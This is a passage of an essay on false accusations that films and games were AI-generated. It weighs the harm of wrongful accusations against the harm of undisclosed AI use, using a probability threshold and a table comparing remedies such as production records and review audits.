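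One viewer, quoted by Creative Bloq, put more responsibility on the studio, telling Amplitude "you did kind of set yourself up there". The viewer has a point, because a studio that knows its film resembles a popular kind of AI clip can publish footage of the shoot on the same day, which is far easier than repairing the damage later. Amplitude took ten days. But this criticism depends on the studio having known about the resemblance, and the directors say they had never seen a film like theirs. A resemblance to AI clips is also weak evidence of AI use. If makers had to give up every style that generators copy, they would eventually have few styles left, since generators learn from human work.

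Plunkett went further and approached every piece of key art as "guilty until proven innocent". Plunkett was describing a state of mind more than proposing a rule, and called so much scepticism "deeply unhealthy". Because some studios hide their AI use, it is reasonable to trust all of them less. But presuming guilt would be an unfair rule for public accusations, because a studio can hardly prove that it used no generator on any part of a picture. A four-person team with few records would look as guilty as a studio that was hiding something.

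How much proof people need depends on what they mean to do. A player can refuse to buy a game on a hunch, as nobody owes a studio a sale. Telling thousands of strangers that the studio used AI needs more. Suppose a correct accusation does good worth B and a false one does harm worth C. If the accusation has probability p of being right, it does more good than harm on average when

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(B + C)

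If a correct accusation does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the accuser needs to be more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times as large, the accuser needs to be more than 90% sure. If a tenth of trailers are AI-generated and viewers make errors at the rates found in the largest laboratory test, one viewer's verdict of "AI" is right 23% of the time. An accusation based on that alone would be worthwhile only if catching an AI trailer did more than three times as much good as condemning a filmed one did harm. People will disagree about the size of the good and the harm, but few would say that politely asking a studio how it made a storm does nearly as much harm as a wrong accusation.

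Another article on Aftermath falls between Zwiezen's position and Plunkett's. It calls vigilance "healthy and warranted" but warns that false accusations can damage an academic or artistic career, and that constant alertness makes people less open to one another's work. This is the most balanced view of the harms, but it doesn't address when a suspicious viewer should speak up. The calculation above offers one answer, which is to keep watching for AI but require more certainty before making an accusation that could do the maker more harm.

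Timothy Geigner objects to a different kind of prejudgment in Techdirt's *Kotaku's Pre-Judging AI In Gaming Coverage Is Getting Very Dumb*. Zwiezen had opened 16 games during Steam Next Fest, a demo event, and was dismayed to find AI notices on 10 of them. Geigner replied that Zwiezen knew almost nothing else about those games and that journalists should judge how a studio used AI, not merely that it did. Those developers had disclosed their AI use, so his argument doesn't directly address whether someone falsely accused Amplitude. It is indirectly relevant because a false accusation would do less harm if people thought less badly of AI.

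But many critics object to how companies trained the models or to the effect on workers, and making a good game wouldn't resolve either objection. Geigner's treatment of jobs is also weak. He writes that layoffs in the industry peaked in 2024 and have trended downwards since, but a reader pointed out that only one full year of data supports the trend. GDC's survey suggests that job losses rose, with 17% of respondents losing a job in the past 12 months and 11% in the 12 months before. That comparison is imperfect too, because people who lost their jobs earlier may have left the industry and never seen the survey.

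### Reducing one mistake without adding to the other

When people condemn filmed work as AI-generated, the actors, crew and artists lose credit for what they did, and the studio has to spend time proving that it was filmed. Viewers who believe the accusation may also enjoy it less. When people accept undisclosed AI work, the harm is more spread out. Artists lose commissions to cheaper competitors, and buyers pay for human labour they didn't get. Honest studios pay for filming without standing out from those that used AI, and they face more suspicion when another studio's undisclosed use is discovered.

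Buyers may never notice their part of the loss. Among the people in Chen and colleagues' data who were most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite. In every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made. The harm to those who objected to AI art was that they were less able to avoid it, even though they enjoyed the picture.

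Changing how readily people accuse can only trade false accusations for missed uses of AI, or the reverse. Better information would help with both problems, as would limiting the damage after a mistake.

| Remedy | Filmed work condemned | Undisclosed AI accepted | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse only with strong evidence | Less often | More often | Subtle AI use escapes |
| Presume AI until the maker disproves it | More often | Less often | Nearly impossible to disprove |
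| Studios collect production records from contractors | Less often | Less often | Cost and privacy |
| Accusers name a specific fault | Less often | Slightly more often | Real faults can have human causes |
| Remove unsupported "AI" reviews | Less often | Possibly more often | Moderators can't tell either |
| Correct false accusations prominently | As often, with less harm | No change | Depends on accusers' goodwill |

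Production records are the most promising evidence for a studio of Amplitude's size. A contract could require the effects company to keep its project files and hand them over in a dispute. This would also catch cases where a studio honestly denies using AI because a contractor misled it. Plagiarism Today's *Game Developer Falsely Accused of Using AI* (2026), about the game *Crime Scene Cleaner*, allows for such cases when it describes innocent studios as accused of something they "at least didn't do intentionally". The same demand would be excessive for an artist who draws for friends. Taylor and colleagues warn that compulsory verification would take away artists' freedom to keep their methods private.

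Some developers want Steam to audit reviews that accuse a game of using AI, according to Creative Bloq's *AI slop has become a harmful insult*. An auditor could reasonably ask a reviewer to name the suspicious picture or line of dialogue. But to decide whether the accusation was true, the auditor would need the studio's records. Removing every unproven review would silence some people who were right. Developers can already reply to a review publicly, which leaves the accusation in place but lets other buyers compare it with the reply.

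Another option is to make accusers risk something. In the Chinese drawing bets, the stake is partly meant to compensate a wrongly accused artist. It also discourages careless accusations, but some artists proposed high stakes to frighten challengers away, which works just as well for an artist who did use AI. Requiring a public correction from the accuser is a lighter penalty and doesn't favour whoever has more money.

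Better disclosure would help buyers, but studios have reasons to avoid it. Creative Bloq cites a Game Oracle survey of nearly 10,000 Steam releases, in which games with AI notices averaged four reviews in their first month and the others averaged seven. The notices may not have caused the difference, since weaker games may use AI more often, but the figures could still lead a developer not to disclose. One game designer told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." Penalties for false statements would make silence riskier, as would players treating studios that hid their AI use more harshly than those that admitted it from the start.
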